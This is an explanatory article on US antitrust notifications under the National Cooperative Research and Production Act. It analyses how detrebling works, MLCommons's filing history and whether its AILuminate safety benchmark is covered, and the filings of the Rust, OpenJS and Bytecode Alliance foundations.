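# Antitrust notifications by open-source, benchmarking and AI industry consortia under the US cooperative research act

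## What a notification is and what it changes

The *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* is a United States statute on joint research, production and standards work by companies. Congress passed the first version in 1984 and amended it in 1993 and 2004. Under the Act, a group of companies may notify the government of its members and plans, which limits what a private party can win from them in an antitrust lawsuit. A successful plaintiff normally collects treble damages, which are three times its proven loss. If the group has notified the government, the plaintiff collects only the loss itself, plus interest and legal costs, a limit lawyers call detrebling.

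The notification is the letter and supporting material sent to the Justice Department's Antitrust Division and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal competition law. The Justice Department then publishes a short text about it, called the notice, in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal.

Filing is voluntary. Thirty-two research ventures had filed by the end of January 1986, most of them in older fields such as steel, concrete, truck transmissions and oil drilling (Christopher Wright, *The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984*, 1986). Filers now include several bodies that matter to artificial intelligence. MLCommons publishes benchmarks for AI systems, the Rust Foundation and the OpenJS Foundation look after widely used open-source software, and The Open Group is a standards consortium. Searches of the Federal Register turn up no notice for the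 Frontier Model Forum, the main safety body of the frontier labs (the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models). How much the Forum's members forgo depends on what a notification does and what the law gives them without one.

### Why joint research carries antitrust risk

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the oldest federal antitrust law, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Almost any contract restrains trade somehow, so the Supreme Court reads the section as banning only unreasonable restraints. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or dividing up markets, as unreasonable, and so illegal, without any proof of their effects. The FTC explains in its guide to the antitrust laws that a defendant can offer no defense or justification under this per se rule. Courts judge most other agreements under the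 rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition and considering the industry, the purpose of the restraint and the parties' market power.

Two rivals that share a laboratory avoid paying twice for the same experiments and may attempt work that neither could afford alone, but they may also stop competing with each other. The congressional conferees who settled the 1984 text named four dangers for courts to look for: a venture can include so many of the capable firms that few independent efforts remain, it can shut out a competitor that needs the results, its members can agree to slow innovation, and their discussions of research can extend to the prices and output of products already on sale.

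The third danger had already led to a case. In 1969 the government obtained a consent decree against the major American carmakers over their joint program to develop pollution controls. A working device would have raised the industry's costs without increasing sales, and the program had no deadline, so the government alleged that the members had an incentive to delay. The decree barred them from conspiring to delay or obstruct the development and installation of the devices. Ten years later a federal appeals court ruled on a private suit against Kodak by its competitor Berkey Photo. Kodak had worked with General Electric on a new camera flash on condition that General Electric tell no other camera maker about it. The court found that this had kept a desirable invention off the market for two years to suit Kodak, but it declined to treat joint development as illegal per se.

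Private suits like Berkey are expensive to lose. Section 4 of the Clayton Act, codified as *Suits by persons injured* (2024), entitles anyone whose business was injured by an antitrust violation to triple damages, the cost of suit and a reasonable attorney's fee.

Congress acted in 1984 because the Reagan administration and much of industry blamed the fear of treble damages for weak American spending on research. The trade deficit was growing at the time, and Japan's government was organizing joint research among Japanese firms. The House approved its bill by 417 votes to 0 and the Senate by 97 to 0. Supporters could point to the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a Texas research company with more than twenty corporate owners, each of which had been threatened with a suit by a prominent plaintiffs' law firm. In 1993 Congress extended the law from research to joint production.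 The findings in the *National Cooperative Production Amendments of 1993* state that people may have "mistakenly perceived" the antitrust laws as a bar to useful cooperation. The 2004 amendments added standards development organizations, which write voluntary technical standards by open and balanced procedures. In a House debate, printed in the Congressional Record as *Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2003* (2003), the sponsors had complained that these bodies were repeatedly drawn into lawsuits between other companies.

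It is hard to say how much research the fear of lawsuits prevented. Justice Department officials told Congress that legal uncertainty was holding ventures back, but they could not name one that had failed to form for that reason, and several law professors argued that the courts were already lenient. The professors had a point, since no court had ever condemned joint research as such. Detrebling was new, but Wright concluded that the Act largely wrote existing doctrine into statute.

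### Which activities count

The Act defines a joint venture as a group of activities, and it needs no separate company. Two or more persons qualify if they act together for a purpose listed in section 2(a)(6). The list includes three kinds of research: theoretical analysis, experimentation or systematic study of phenomena; the development or testing of basic engineering techniques; and the extension of scientific or technical findings into practical application for experiment and demonstration, including building and testing prototypes. It also covers the production of a product, process or service, testing in connection with that production, the collection, exchange and analysis of research or production information, and any combination of these purposes. The venture may run its own facilities, keep its work proprietary, apply for patents and license the results.

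Section 2(b) then takes eight kinds of conduct back out of the definition:

1. Competitors exchange information about costs, sales, profitability, prices, marketing or distribution that the venture does not reasonably require.
2. Members agree on, or otherwise restrict or require, the marketing, distribution or provision of any product, process or service. They may still distribute the venture's own output among themselves and license the intellectual property it develops.
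3. Members restrict or require the sale, licensing or sharing of inventions or products from outside the venture, or restrict or require a member's participation in other research. The exception is for terms reasonably required to stop misappropriation of what members contribute or of the venture's results.
4. Competitors allocate a market.
5. Competitors exchange information about production outside the venture that the venture does not reasonably require.
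6. Members restrict, require or otherwise agree on production outside the venture.
7. The venture uses existing facilities for its production, unless it is making a new product or technology.
8. Members restrict or require one another's participation in any other activity, alone or jointly, where the venture does not reasonably require it.

Some of the Act's exceptions are stricter than others. Competitors who exchange cost or production data can defend the exchange by showing that the venture reasonably needed it, but the Act allows no such defense for allocating a market or agreeing on what each will produce outside the venture.

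Conduct on the list falls outside the Act's definition of a joint venture, so it gets none of the Act's benefits. This does not make it automatically illegal, but ordinary antitrust law applies, including the per se rule. A single organization can easily run a protected experiment and hold an unprotected conversation about prices in the same week.

### What a venture gets without filing

A venture that fits the definition receives two benefits even if it doesn't file a notification. The Justice Department's guide *Filing a Notification Under the NCRPA*, last updated in April 2025, describes both as automatic.

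One is the rule of reason. Under section 3, no court may hold that making or performing a joint venture's contract is illegal per se. The court must examine the effects in properly defined markets, including research and development markets, and since 1993 it must also consider worldwide capacity where appropriate. The rule applies to both government and private suits under the federal antitrust laws or a similar state law.

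The rule of reason can allow large research ventures. Congress heard testimony in the 1980s that a venture with 15 to 20 percent of the relevant research market was unlikely to do harm, and the conferees saw little danger of a venture having too many members where four or five others of equal size remained possible. They also accepted that a venture could include a whole industry if the research needed that scale. In 1985 the Justice Department cleared a research venture among the only four American manufacturers of centrifugal pumps. Large ventures still carry antitrust risk, and an agreement to slow research would be hard to defend even under the rule of reason.

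The other automatic benefit is that defendants can sometimes recover their attorney's fees. In an ordinary antitrust case, a winning plaintiff recovers its fees and a winning defendant does not. Section 5 keeps the plaintiff's right but also lets defendants recover their fees if the claim, or the way the plaintiff litigated it, was "frivolous, unreasonable, without foundation, or in bad faith". The House had wanted to award fees to whoever won. Congress chose the narrower test, borrowed from employment discrimination cases, to avoid deterring plaintiffs with honest claims. A joint venture usually means several defendants with separate lawyers, so a plaintiff who sues in bad faith could face a very large bill.

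A venture gets both benefits whether or not it files, and the only protection a notification adds is detrebling. Wright also found in the conference report that not filing creates no presumption that a venture has broken the law.

### How a notification works

Any party to a written agreement to form a venture may file on behalf of the whole venture within 90 days of entering into the agreement, and must send the notification to both agencies at the same time. For a research venture, the notification gives the venture's name, its members' names and addresses, and its nature and objectives. A production venture must also give the nationality of each member and of anyone who controls a member. Detrebling covers a production venture's production only if its principal facilities are in the United States or its territories and every controlling person is American or comes from a country whose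 antitrust law treats Americans no worse than its own nationals in such ventures.

The venture sends a draft of the notice with its letter, along with the name of a person who can approve the final wording. The Justice Department's *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*, a procedural chapter for Antitrust Division staff, sets out the next steps. Staff check whether the notification discloses anything that merits a preliminary antitrust inquiry, and they prepare the notice. The venture has two working days to object to the text. If they cannot agree on it, the venture may withdraw the notification at any time before publication, but it then has no protection.

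The government has 30 days after receiving a notification to publish a notice of it. Protection begins when the notice appears or, if it is late, when the 30 days run out. Section 6(c), as worded, still requires a notice to appear eventually. MLCommons and other filers have had notices published late.

The venture must then report each change in membership to both agencies within 90 days, in a supplemental notification that need only name the members who have joined or left. According to the conference report that Wright cites, if the venture fails to disclose a new member, every member loses protection once the 90 days have passed. Under the Act, if the venture's aims change, the original notification still protects the activities it described, and only the new activity lacks protection until the venture reports it. The Justice Department nonetheless tells filers to report every relevant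 change in members or aims within 90 days.

The public sees only the notice, which identifies the venture's members and describes the planned activity "in general terms". Everything else in the notification is exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act, and the agencies may release it only in a judicial or administrative proceeding and under a protective order. The same restrictions apply to information the agencies obtain while investigating the venture for a possible antitrust violation.

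Detrebling covers conduct within the scope of the notification, which the public never sees, so people who read only the Federal Register notice cannot tell exactly what is covered. The notice may describe a venture's work in two general sentences when the notification takes twenty pages. The Justice Department (1993) let the parties decide how much to disclose, but warned that their protection depends on whether the notification is adequate. A very vague notification is not adequate, and the conferees gave the example of a venture that describes its aim as research "to promote the mutual interests of the parties". Good-faith errors in the paperwork do not remove the protection.

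Publishing a notice does not mean that the agencies approve or certify the venture. Staff prepare and publish the notice even if they have opened an inquiry into the same venture. Under the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of joint venture* section, a defendant may introduce the filing and the publication as evidence only to show that detrebling applies. Nobody may use the agencies' handling of the notification to support or answer an antitrust claim. A group that wants the government's opinion of its plans must separately request a business review letter, in which the Antitrust Division states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. Some ventures in the 1980s filed a notification and then also requested a review letter.

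### What the limit is worth

Suppose a plaintiff proves that a venture's conduct cost it $100 million, and that five years passed between the first injury and the judgment. Without a notification the award is $300 million. With one, it is $100 million plus interest. At an assumed 4 percent a year, compounded yearly, the interest comes to $21.7 million:

$100 million × 1.04⁵ ≈ $121.7 million

The notification has saved the defendants about $178 million, or 59 percent of the treble award. In both cases the defendants also owe the plaintiff's costs and attorney's fee.

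Detrebling would save a defendant two thirds of a treble award if no interest were added. But section 4(d) entitles the plaintiff to interest from the earliest date for which it can establish injury until the date of judgment, unless the court finds that unjust. A plaintiff with a treble claim has no comparable right. The court may add simple interest on the actual damages, but only from the day the plaintiff served its complaint, and the example leaves that possibility out. The longer a case takes, the less a notification saves. After ten years at 4 percent, the limited award in the example would reach $148 million, and the saving would fall to about half of the treble award. After about 28 years, interest would eliminate the saving.

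The compounding is an assumption, because the Act uses the rate that federal courts apply to their judgments but does not specify how to compound it. With simple interest, the five-year figure would be $120 million, which makes little difference.

The timing of the lawsuit matters more. Section 4 limits a plaintiff to its actual loss only if the claim results from conduct within the scope of a notification and was filed after the notification took effect. The date of the conduct does not matter. Suppose a venture signs its agreement on January 1, sends its notification on April 1 and has protection by May 1 at the latest. If its members injure a competitor in February, the competitor can recover treble damages if it sues in April, but only its actual loss if it sues in June. A venture can therefore protect its first months retroactively, as long as the notification describes what it was doing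 and nobody sues before the notification takes effect. This is a reading of the statute's text, and Wright, writing in 1986, had found no reported litigation under the Act that could have tested it.

### What a notification does not stop

Section 4 changes only the damages that can be recovered. It caps them for private plaintiffs and states suing under the Clayton Act, and for claims under state laws that resemble the antitrust laws.

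The Justice Department and the FTC can still sue to block a venture or break it up. Wright expected the government to become the main plaintiff against research ventures because the Act had weakened everyone else's incentive to sue. The federal government can also sue as an injured customer and recover three times its loss under the U.S. Code's *Suits by United States; amount of recovery; prejudgment interest*. Section 4 does not mention that provision, so, read literally, a venture that overcharged a federal agency would face treble damages whether or not it had filed.

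A notification also leaves criminal liability unchanged. A Sherman Act conviction can bring a fine of up to $100 million for a corporation, and up to $1 million and ten years in prison for an individual. In practice, the Justice Department's *Antitrust Statutes*, a chapter of guidance for federal prosecutors, reserves criminal prosecution for per se violations such as price fixing and bid rigging. A real research venture is unlikely to be prosecuted because the rule of reason applies to it automatically, whether or not it files a notification.

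Private plaintiffs can still ask a court for an injunction. A competitor may sue solely to burden a rival, since defending a lawsuit takes time and money regardless of the damages. When General Motors and Toyota set up a joint car plant in the 1980s, Chrysler sued them, then dropped the suit one day before announcing a similar venture with Mitsubishi.

The Act also does not protect ventures from claims under foreign competition law. It covers only claims under US federal and state law, so a venture whose members sell in Europe or Japan has to satisfy the authorities there separately.

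Two more gaps depend on the venture's own behavior. A defendant cannot get detrebling for conduct that violates an earlier court decree or agency order against the same conduct in the venture, or for conduct the notification did not cover. John Conyers, a cosponsor of the 2004 amendments, said during the House debate that standards bodies that go beyond their disclosure still face treble damages. If a venture told the agencies about a testing program and then began to coordinate when its members release products, it would have no protection from treble damages for the coordination. A supplemental notification would not help, because section 2(b) excludes that kind of agreement from the definition of a joint venture.

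## MLCommons: how a benchmarking association files

MLCommons is an association of companies, universities and individuals that writes tests for AI systems and publishes the results. Its best-known tests are the MLPerf speed benchmarks. MLPerf Training measures how long each entrant's system takes to train the same model to the same quality. MLPerf Inference measures how quickly a system answers requests with a trained model. The association's home page, *Better AI for Everyone*, lists further versions for phones, cars, storage systems and very small devices. It also lists AILuminate, a safety benchmark released in December 2024, which rates language models on how they respond to prompts that invite harmful answers.

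MLCommons first notified the agencies in September 2020. The Federal Register's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2020) lists 46 members: 41 companies, four universities and one individual. The founding members include Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Qualcomm, Graphcore, Groq and Cerebras, which compete to sell AI chips. Dell, Fujitsu and Inspur build servers around such chips. Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Alibaba buy the hardware in bulk and also develop AI models. Later Federal Register notices have the same title but different dates. The May 25, 2021 notice adds Super Micro and Lenovo, two more server makers, and the January 2, 2026 notice adds Amazon's services company.

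### Why a benchmark might end in court

When competitors write a benchmark together, they agree on what counts as a good product. They choose the models to run, the accuracy a system must reach and the rules for tuning the software, and each choice suits some designs better than others. Suppose a startup builds a chip that does well when it handles many requests at once, but the members adopt a test that sends one request at a time. The startup scores badly and loses customers who choose chips by their scores. It could sue, alleging that its established rivals picked the test to keep it out of the market.

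The startup might well lose, because under the rule of reason it would have to prove harm to competition as well as to its own sales. But it could name dozens of large technology companies as defendants, and under US antitrust law each participant in an unlawful agreement is liable for the whole award, so even a small member could in principle owe all of it. Detrebling cuts that exposure by two thirds before interest, and MLCommons maintains this protection by filing a letter every few months.

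Benchmarking fits comfortably within the Act's definition of a joint venture. The members study systems experimentally, test engineering techniques and exchange research information, all of which section 2(a)(6) lists. But engineers who compare chips could easily start discussing prices and sales, and section 2(b) excludes that exchange unless the benchmark reasonably requires it. A rule about how members may quote their scores in advertising is harder to classify, because section 2(b) also excludes agreements that restrict the marketing of members' products, and a plaintiff could argue that the rule does this.

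### The notice of March 7, 2025

The Federal Register's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (March 7, 2025) is a typical supplemental notice. It takes up less than a page and consists mostly of names.

The notice opens by stating that MLCommons filed with the Attorney General and the FTC on December 2, 2024, "disclosing changes in its membership". The purpose was to extend the Act's limit on antitrust damages. The 2020 notice uses "invoking" instead of "extending" because the first notification starts the protection and a supplemental notification keeps it up to date.

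The new members follow, each with a city and a state or country. Twelve are organizations, including Huawei, HP, NetApp and Lambda, and 20 are individuals, from Bishalgarh in India to Durham in North Carolina. In 2020 MLCommons had one individual among its 46 members. In the Federal Register notice of March 26, 2026, 13 of the 18 new members were individuals. The Act requires the names of all members, so MLCommons has to report one researcher in Tainan as promptly as Huawei. Individuals also benefit from being reported, since a plaintiff could name them as defendants.

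The notice then lists nine withdrawals. Four of the companies have addresses in China (Inspur, xFusion, Chip-hop and Foxconn Industrial Internet), two are Korean chip companies (Rebellions and DeepX), and the other three are Femtosense, SiWave and STMicroelectronics. The notice includes no reasons. Some departures from MLCommons have ordinary corporate explanations. For example, the Federal Register notice of August 30, 2022 lists the withdrawal of Xilinx, which AMD, another founding member, had bought that year.

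Not every entry marks a company actually joining or leaving. IEIT Systems of Shandong joined in the same notice in which Inspur of Beijing left, and they are probably the same server business under a new name. Similarly, the Federal Register notice of October 6, 2023 lists Gigabyte Technology as leaving and Giga Computing Technology, also of New Taipei, as joining. Huawei was a returning member, since MLCommons had reported its withdrawal a year earlier, in the notice of December 15, 2023.

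After the names, the notice states that there have been no other changes in the membership "or planned activity of the group research project", which matters for the safety benchmark. MLCommons adds that membership remains open and that it intends to report all further changes. The last two paragraphs give the dates and page numbers of the original notice and the notice immediately before this one.

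The notice gives neither joining dates nor a full list of members. To find out who belongs to MLCommons today, a reader has to start with the 46 founders, work through every notice since, and remove duplicates. Of the 12 newcomers in the Federal Register notice of January 13, 2022, six had already appeared in the notice of October 22, 2021. The repetition does no legal harm, but the public record is an unreliable list of members.

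### Chinese members and the nationality rule

The list includes Huawei, to which the US government restricts exports. The Act treats Huawei like any other member, because a research venture's protection does not depend on its members' home countries.

MLCommons has had Chinese members from the start. Alibaba, Inspur, Oppo, Nettrix and Enflame all gave Chinese addresses in 2020. The server maker New H3C joined in the Federal Register notice of March 15, 2022. An institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences joined in the Federal Register notice of June 13, 2022 and had left by the Federal Register notice of June 16, 2023. Baidu's American subsidiary, a founding member, withdrew in the Federal Register notice of February 6, 2024. None of this changed what a plaintiff could recover from the others. (Export controls are a separate matter, and a notification gives no exemption from them.)

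If the members went from testing chips to making one together, the Act's conditions on facilities and nationality would apply, and MLCommons would have to find out who controls each member. A Chinese owner would meet the nationality condition only if Chinese antitrust law treats American companies in joint production ventures as well as it treats Chinese ones.

The addresses in the notices would not be enough to establish who controls each member. Horizon Robotics, a Chinese company, gave an address in Cupertino, and Moffett AI Technology Shenzhen gave one in Los Altos. MLCommons has had no reason to determine who controls its members, because writing a test and publishing the scores is research. A paid grading service would be closer to production, which under the Act includes providing a service.

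### Twenty-five filings

The table covers the original notification and the 24 supplemental notifications through January 2026, the latest for which searches found a notice. At its usual pace, MLCommons would have filed again in April 2026.

| Filing date | Days since previous filing | Publication date | Days from filing to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 15, 2020 | – | September 29, 2020 | 14 |
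| January 5, 2021 | 112 | January 19, 2021 | 14 |
| February 12, 2021 | 38 | April 8, 2021 | 55 |
| April 28, 2021 | 75 | May 25, 2021 | 27 |
| July 12, 2021 | 75 | August 23, 2021 | 42 |
| September 23, 2021 | 73 | October 22, 2021 | 29 |
| December 3, 2021 | 71 | January 13, 2022 | 41 |
| February 25, 2022 | 84 | March 15, 2022 | 18 |
| May 10, 2022 | 74 | June 13, 2022 | 34 |
| July 25, 2022 | 76 | August 30, 2022 | 36 |
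| October 14, 2022 | 81 | November 8, 2022 | 25 |
| December 23, 2022 | 70 | January 24, 2023 | 32 |
| March 15, 2023 | 82 | May 12, 2023 | 58 |
| May 25, 2023 | 71 | June 16, 2023 | 22 |
| August 17, 2023 | 84 | October 6, 2023 | 50 |
| November 2, 2023 | 77 | December 15, 2023 | 43 |
| January 22, 2024 | 81 | February 6, 2024 | 15 |
| April 3, 2024 | 72 | April 16, 2024 | 13 |
| June 13, 2024 | 71 | September 12, 2024 | 91 |
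| December 2, 2024 | 172 | March 7, 2025 | 95 |
| February 26, 2025 | 86 | March 18, 2025 | 20 |
| May 16, 2025 | 79 | June 11, 2025 | 26 |
| August 5, 2025 | 81 | August 18, 2025 | 13 |
| October 30, 2025 | 86 | January 2, 2026 | 64 |
| January 29, 2026 | 91 | March 26, 2026 | 56 |

### What the gaps show about the 90-day rule

Twenty of the 24 gaps are between 70 and 86 days long. MLCommons filed this regularly even when it had little to report. For example, the Federal Register notice of November 8, 2022 contains only two arrivals and two departures. The regularity suggests that someone at the association or its law firm schedules the filings around the 90-day rule.

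Filing at regular intervals is a sensible way to comply. The 90 days run from each change in membership, and MLCommons lets people join at any time, so in theory it has a separate deadline for every member. Regular filing makes it unnecessary to track them. If a filing is complete on the day it is submitted, the next change can happen no earlier than the following day, and must be reported within 90 days. A second complete filing up to 91 days after the first is therefore on time for every change since the first.

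MLCommons filed on January 29, 2026, 91 days after its previous filing on October 30, 2025. A member who joined on October 31 had to be reported by January 29, so the filing was late only if someone joined on October 30 and was left off that day's list.

MLCommons could more easily have missed a deadline during the other two long gaps. It sent its first supplemental notification 112 days after the original. The Federal Register notice of January 19, 2021 lists 13 new members, and MLCommons reported them on time if they all joined on or after October 7, 2020. For the 172-day gap in 2024, MLCommons met every deadline if all 32 new members joined and all nine departing members left between September 3 and December 2. Any change between June 14 and September 2 was reported late. Nobody outside the association can tell whether it met the deadlines without knowing when members joined or left.

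The membership numbers make a late report likely but fall well short of proving it. MLCommons had reported 17 new members in the Federal Register notice of April 16, 2024 and another 17 in the notice of September 12, 2024, each covering about 70 days. At that rate, it would add about 21 members in 90 days, not 32. But membership does not grow at a steady rate, and a benchmark round that attracts many entrants could account for the difference.

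The Justice Department isn't necessarily to blame for the 172 days between MLCommons' June and December 2024 filings, because the Act doesn't require a venture to wait for one notice to be published before filing the next. MLCommons may have been waiting for the notice of its June filing, which did not appear until September 12, but it did not wait the next time. It filed on February 26, 2025, while its December filing was still unpublished, and the Federal Register notice of March 18, 2025 followed the previous one by 11 days.

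A late report could have affected every member. If one of the 12 organizations joined on July 1, 2024, MLCommons had to report it by September 29. Under the conferees' reading of the 1984 text, missing that date would have cost every member, old or new, its protection. They would have regained it, without anyone having to admit a mistake, when the December notification took effect at the start of January 2025. A competitor that sued during those three months could have claimed treble damages from any of them, but one that sued in February 2025 could have recovered only its actual loss, even for the same conduct, because the limit depends on when the plaintiff files the claim.

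A short gap between filings does not prove that a filing was on time either, because MLCommons could overlook a member in one filing and add it late in the next.

### Late notices

The Justice Department missed its 30-day deadline for publishing a notice with 13 of MLCommons's 25 notices, more often than MLCommons could have missed its own 90-day deadline. The median was 32 days, but the times varied widely. The Federal Register notice of August 18, 2025 appeared after 13 days. Early filings were not reliably faster, as the notices of April 8, 2021 and May 12, 2023 took 55 and 58 days. The two slowest notices, at 91 and 95 days, were consecutive.

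The wait for publication seems to depend on the department rather than on the content of the filings. Staff publish notices in batches. The Federal Register's *06/22/2026 Issue* (2026) groups 1EdTech, ASTM International, the Bytecode Alliance Foundation and others under a single heading. On March 26, 2026, the department printed notices on one page for the Rust Foundation, which had waited 62 days, MLCommons (56 days) and the OpenGMSL Association (27 days). BIOMAP, a medical consortium on the same page, had waited 180 days for its previous notice, almost twice MLCommons's longest wait.

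Despite these delays, protection begins no later than 30 days after filing, provided that the department eventually publishes a notice. The December 2, 2024 filing therefore took effect around January 1, 2025, some 65 days before its notice was published. Quicker publication helps the venture slightly by starting the protection sooner. The April 2024 filing, for example, took effect after 13 days instead of 30.

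Potential plaintiffs lose out. A company that considered suing HP in February 2025 over its part in an MLCommons benchmark would have found no public sign that HP was a member, or that the damages might be limited. Its lawyers would have learned this on March 7. Two months is a long time to lack that information, because whether damages are actual or treble can greatly affect a decision to sue.

### Whether the 2020 notification covers AILuminate

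The Justice Department has repeatedly stated in its notices on MLCommons, through the one of March 26, 2026, and in the same words each time, that the group's planned activity has not changed. The protection for AILuminate, the group's safety benchmark, therefore appears to rest on what MLCommons told the agencies in September 2020, four years before it released the benchmark.

According to the original notice, MLCommons planned to advance the science of machine learning and increase its positive impact on society. It would carry out or fund joint research and development on "the measurement and validation of machine learning", publish the results, and provide other resources to scientists and the public. It would also undertake any other activities its board approved.

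Measurement and validation describe AILuminate well. The benchmark consists of prompts, a method for judging the answers and a published grade, and the notice does not limit measurement to speed. The notice does not mention MLPerf by name, although MLPerf already existed. The founders included companies that develop models, so there was no reason to assume that the association would only ever test chips.

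A plaintiff's lawyer would stress the differences between speed tests and safety tests. A speed test times a computer on an agreed task, while a safety test requires people to decide which answers are harmful, and reasonable companies disagree about that. A chatbot developer with a poor grade could complain that its rivals had written their own product policies into the test and then published the result to its customers. The lawyer would add that the 2020 description does not contain the word "safety", and that a venture to compare processors should not be able to start judging its members' competitors without telling anyone.

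That argument is probably too narrow. Research programs develop, and if a venture lost its protection whenever it measured something new, few ventures would still be protected after five years. But MLCommons should not rely on the vaguer parts of the description. A promise to increase the positive impact of AI on society is not much more specific than "mutual interests", the conferees' example of an inadequate aim. The clause about activities that the board may approve is weaker still, because in 2020 MLCommons could not disclose decisions that its board had not yet made. If a court accepted that clause, any venture could notify the government once and be protected for whatever its board later approved.

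The full notification might settle the question, but it is confidential. MLCommons may have described future safety work in it or written only about hardware performance.

Designing the prompts, running the test and publishing the grades are all forms of measurement and reporting. But if the members agreed to sell only models above a certain grade, they would be restricting their own products, and section 2(b) would exclude the agreement, however well MLCommons had described it. A customer that decides independently to buy only highly rated models does not raise this problem.

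The repeated "no change" sentence is weak evidence that AILuminate falls within the scope. MLCommons may regard the safety work as part of what it described in 2020, but the sentence may equally be standard wording that nobody has reconsidered since the first supplemental notification. The agencies' silence is not further evidence, because they do not approve the ventures whose notices they publish.

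If MLCommons is wrong, only its safety work would be exposed to treble damages, because the original notification would still cover the speed benchmarks. MLCommons could close that gap by adding one sentence about safety evaluation to the letters it already sends both agencies about every 80 days. As section 4 is written, the addition would protect AILuminate against any suit filed after the new notification took effect, including a suit over earlier conduct. A plaintiff who had already sued could present the addition as an admission that the safety work had not been covered before, so the best time to file it is before anyone sues. MLCommons could also reduce that risk by describing the sentence as a clarification.

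## Open-source foundations and Linux Foundation projects: who files

The members of an open-source foundation share a working program, whereas MLCommons members share a test and continue to sell their own chips. Anyone may read the program's code, copy it, change it and build it into a product, usually without paying. Competing companies often rely on the same program and don't want a rival to control it, so they hand it to a nonprofit foundation that they govern together. Each member pays dues, and the largest payers usually get a seat on the board, which sets the budget. Engineers, many of them employed by members, decide what goes into the code.

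The Linux Foundation is the best-known host for this kind of work. It started with the Linux operating system and now also hosts Kubernetes, which runs software across many servers, and PyTorch, a toolkit for building AI models. Several of its projects have notified the agencies, but the record doesn't show that all of them do.

### What publishing the code changes

Publishing code addresses much of what worried Congress in 1984. The conferees feared that a venture could shut out a competitor that needed its results, but a competitor can download published code. Berkey Photo would have had a much weaker complaint if Kodak and General Electric had published their flash design. Members would also struggle to slow an open project on purpose, because outsiders can fork it, meaning they can copy the code and continue the work without the members.

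A fork does not include everything, though. The Rust Foundation, which supports the Rust programming language, manages the language's trademark and the technical infrastructure its developers use. A company that forked Rust would get neither. A fork of a protocol, a set of rules for exchanging data between programs, can be nearly worthless. If a startup publishes its own version of a popular protocol, its customers can't connect to anyone who uses the original.

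The members' technical choices can therefore still harm competitors. Suppose the members adopt a security feature that the two largest of them already support, and a small competitor needs a year to add it. The competitor could lose a year of sales even though it can read the new code the day it appears. If it sued, the members would argue that the feature makes everyone safer.

Publication also does not restrict what members tell each other in meetings. The Open Infrastructure Foundation's *Antitrust Compliance Policy* gives the usual legal view that rivals may cooperate toward goals that help competition, but that antitrust law applies because some members compete. The Linux Foundation's *Antitrust Policy* forbids members to discuss prices, costs, profits, market shares, bids, production capacity or confidential business plans. It also forbids them to discuss the design and release dates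 of their own products. Under the policy, anyone who hears such talk should object, and leave if it continues. Hyperledger, a blockchain project, posts a standard reminder of these rules for its meetings.

The policy is stricter than the Act in places. It bans discussion of costs and production, which section 2(b) would allow where a venture reasonably needs it. It also addresses exclusion by requiring the Linux Foundation to admit qualified applicants on reasonable terms, publish proposed technical requirements for comment by members and non-members, and keep every requirement voluntary. Members may not agree to reject competing standards.

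The policy warns of treble damages but does not mention the Act or the notification letter that could remove them. The board last amended the policy in October 2007, three years after the Act began covering standards bodies.

### Rust, OpenJS and Bytecode

Three open-source foundations have filings that run into 2026. The OpenJS Foundation is a Linux Foundation project. The Rust Foundation and the Bytecode Alliance Foundation, two of the most regular filers, are independent nonprofits.

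OpenJS, which looks after software for JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages, has the oldest file. It first notified the agencies on August 17, 2015 as the Node.js Foundation, named after a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser. The Federal Register notice of September 28, 2015 lists 20 members, including IBM, Microsoft, Intel, PayPal and SAP. They aimed to speed up the development and adoption of open-source technology for network applications. They also planned to coordinate its promotion and produce marketing material, which is close to the conduct that section 2(b) excludes. Advertising a free program together is probably harmless, but the Act would not protect an agreement on how members market their own paid products.

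By the summer of 2019 the body had been renamed OpenJS but kept its 2015 notification. A Department of Justice notice (2019) gives the original filing date under the new name and reports no change in planned activity. MLCommons relies on the same sort of continuity for its safety benchmark.

The Rust Foundation filed on April 14, 2022. The Federal Register notice of May 13, 2022 lists its 31 original members, including Amazon's cloud company, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla, Huawei and a Toyota subsidiary. The foundation's stated aims are to maintain and develop the Rust language, support its developers and users, run the infrastructure and manage the trademark.

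The Bytecode Alliance, with 27 members, filed six days after Rust. It develops tools for WebAssembly, a compact code format that runs in browsers and on servers. According to its Federal Register notice, published on the same day as Rust's, it aims to create a secure platform where developers can run untrusted code on any device or operating system. Amazon, Arm, Futurewei, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla belonged to both ventures from the start.

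Later filings are short:

- **Rust.** In July 2022 it added three companies and lost one, as the Federal Register notice of August 1, 2022 shows. The server maker xFusion joined in the Federal Register notice of February 5, 2024, and a software institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences joined in the Federal Register notice of April 16, 2024. xFusion left in the Federal Register notice of January 2, 2026. A filing of March 27, 2026, which the Federal Register published on June 22, added Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu version of Linux, and the Processing Foundation.
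- **OpenJS.** In March 2024 it added two members and lost three. Amazon's cloud company was one of four arrivals in January 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *OpenJS Foundation Boosts Ranks with AWS and Fresh Faces* (2026), a machine-written summary. The Federal Register notice of March 26, 2026 has one piece of news, the arrival of a company called Socket.
- **Bytecode.** Red Hat, Broadcom, Cisco and Liquid Reply all left in the notice of April 21, 2025, which PolicyRisk's *Tech giants bail on Bytecode Alliance in antitrust-protected exit* (2025) summarizes. The June 2026 notice added Akamai and F5, while Arm and Docker were among those leaving, according to PolicyRisk's *Bytecode Alliance Adds Akamai and F5* (2026).

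These foundations file at less regular intervals than MLCommons. OpenJS's July and December 2023 filings were 146 days apart. It had only one new member and one name change to report, so it met the deadline if that member joined on or after September 21.

The Rust Foundation or its lawyers may be waiting for the notice of one filing to appear before preparing the next, which would make deadlines harder to meet. Rust filed on December 15, 2023, the day the notice of its previous filing appeared, and again on March 27, 2026, one day after another notice. The Justice Department took 84 days to publish the notice of Rust's October 2025 filing, and Rust filed again 21 days later, 105 days after its previous filing. The notice of that later filing reports that three members joined and one left. Rust met the 90-day deadline for all four changes only if none happened before October 25.

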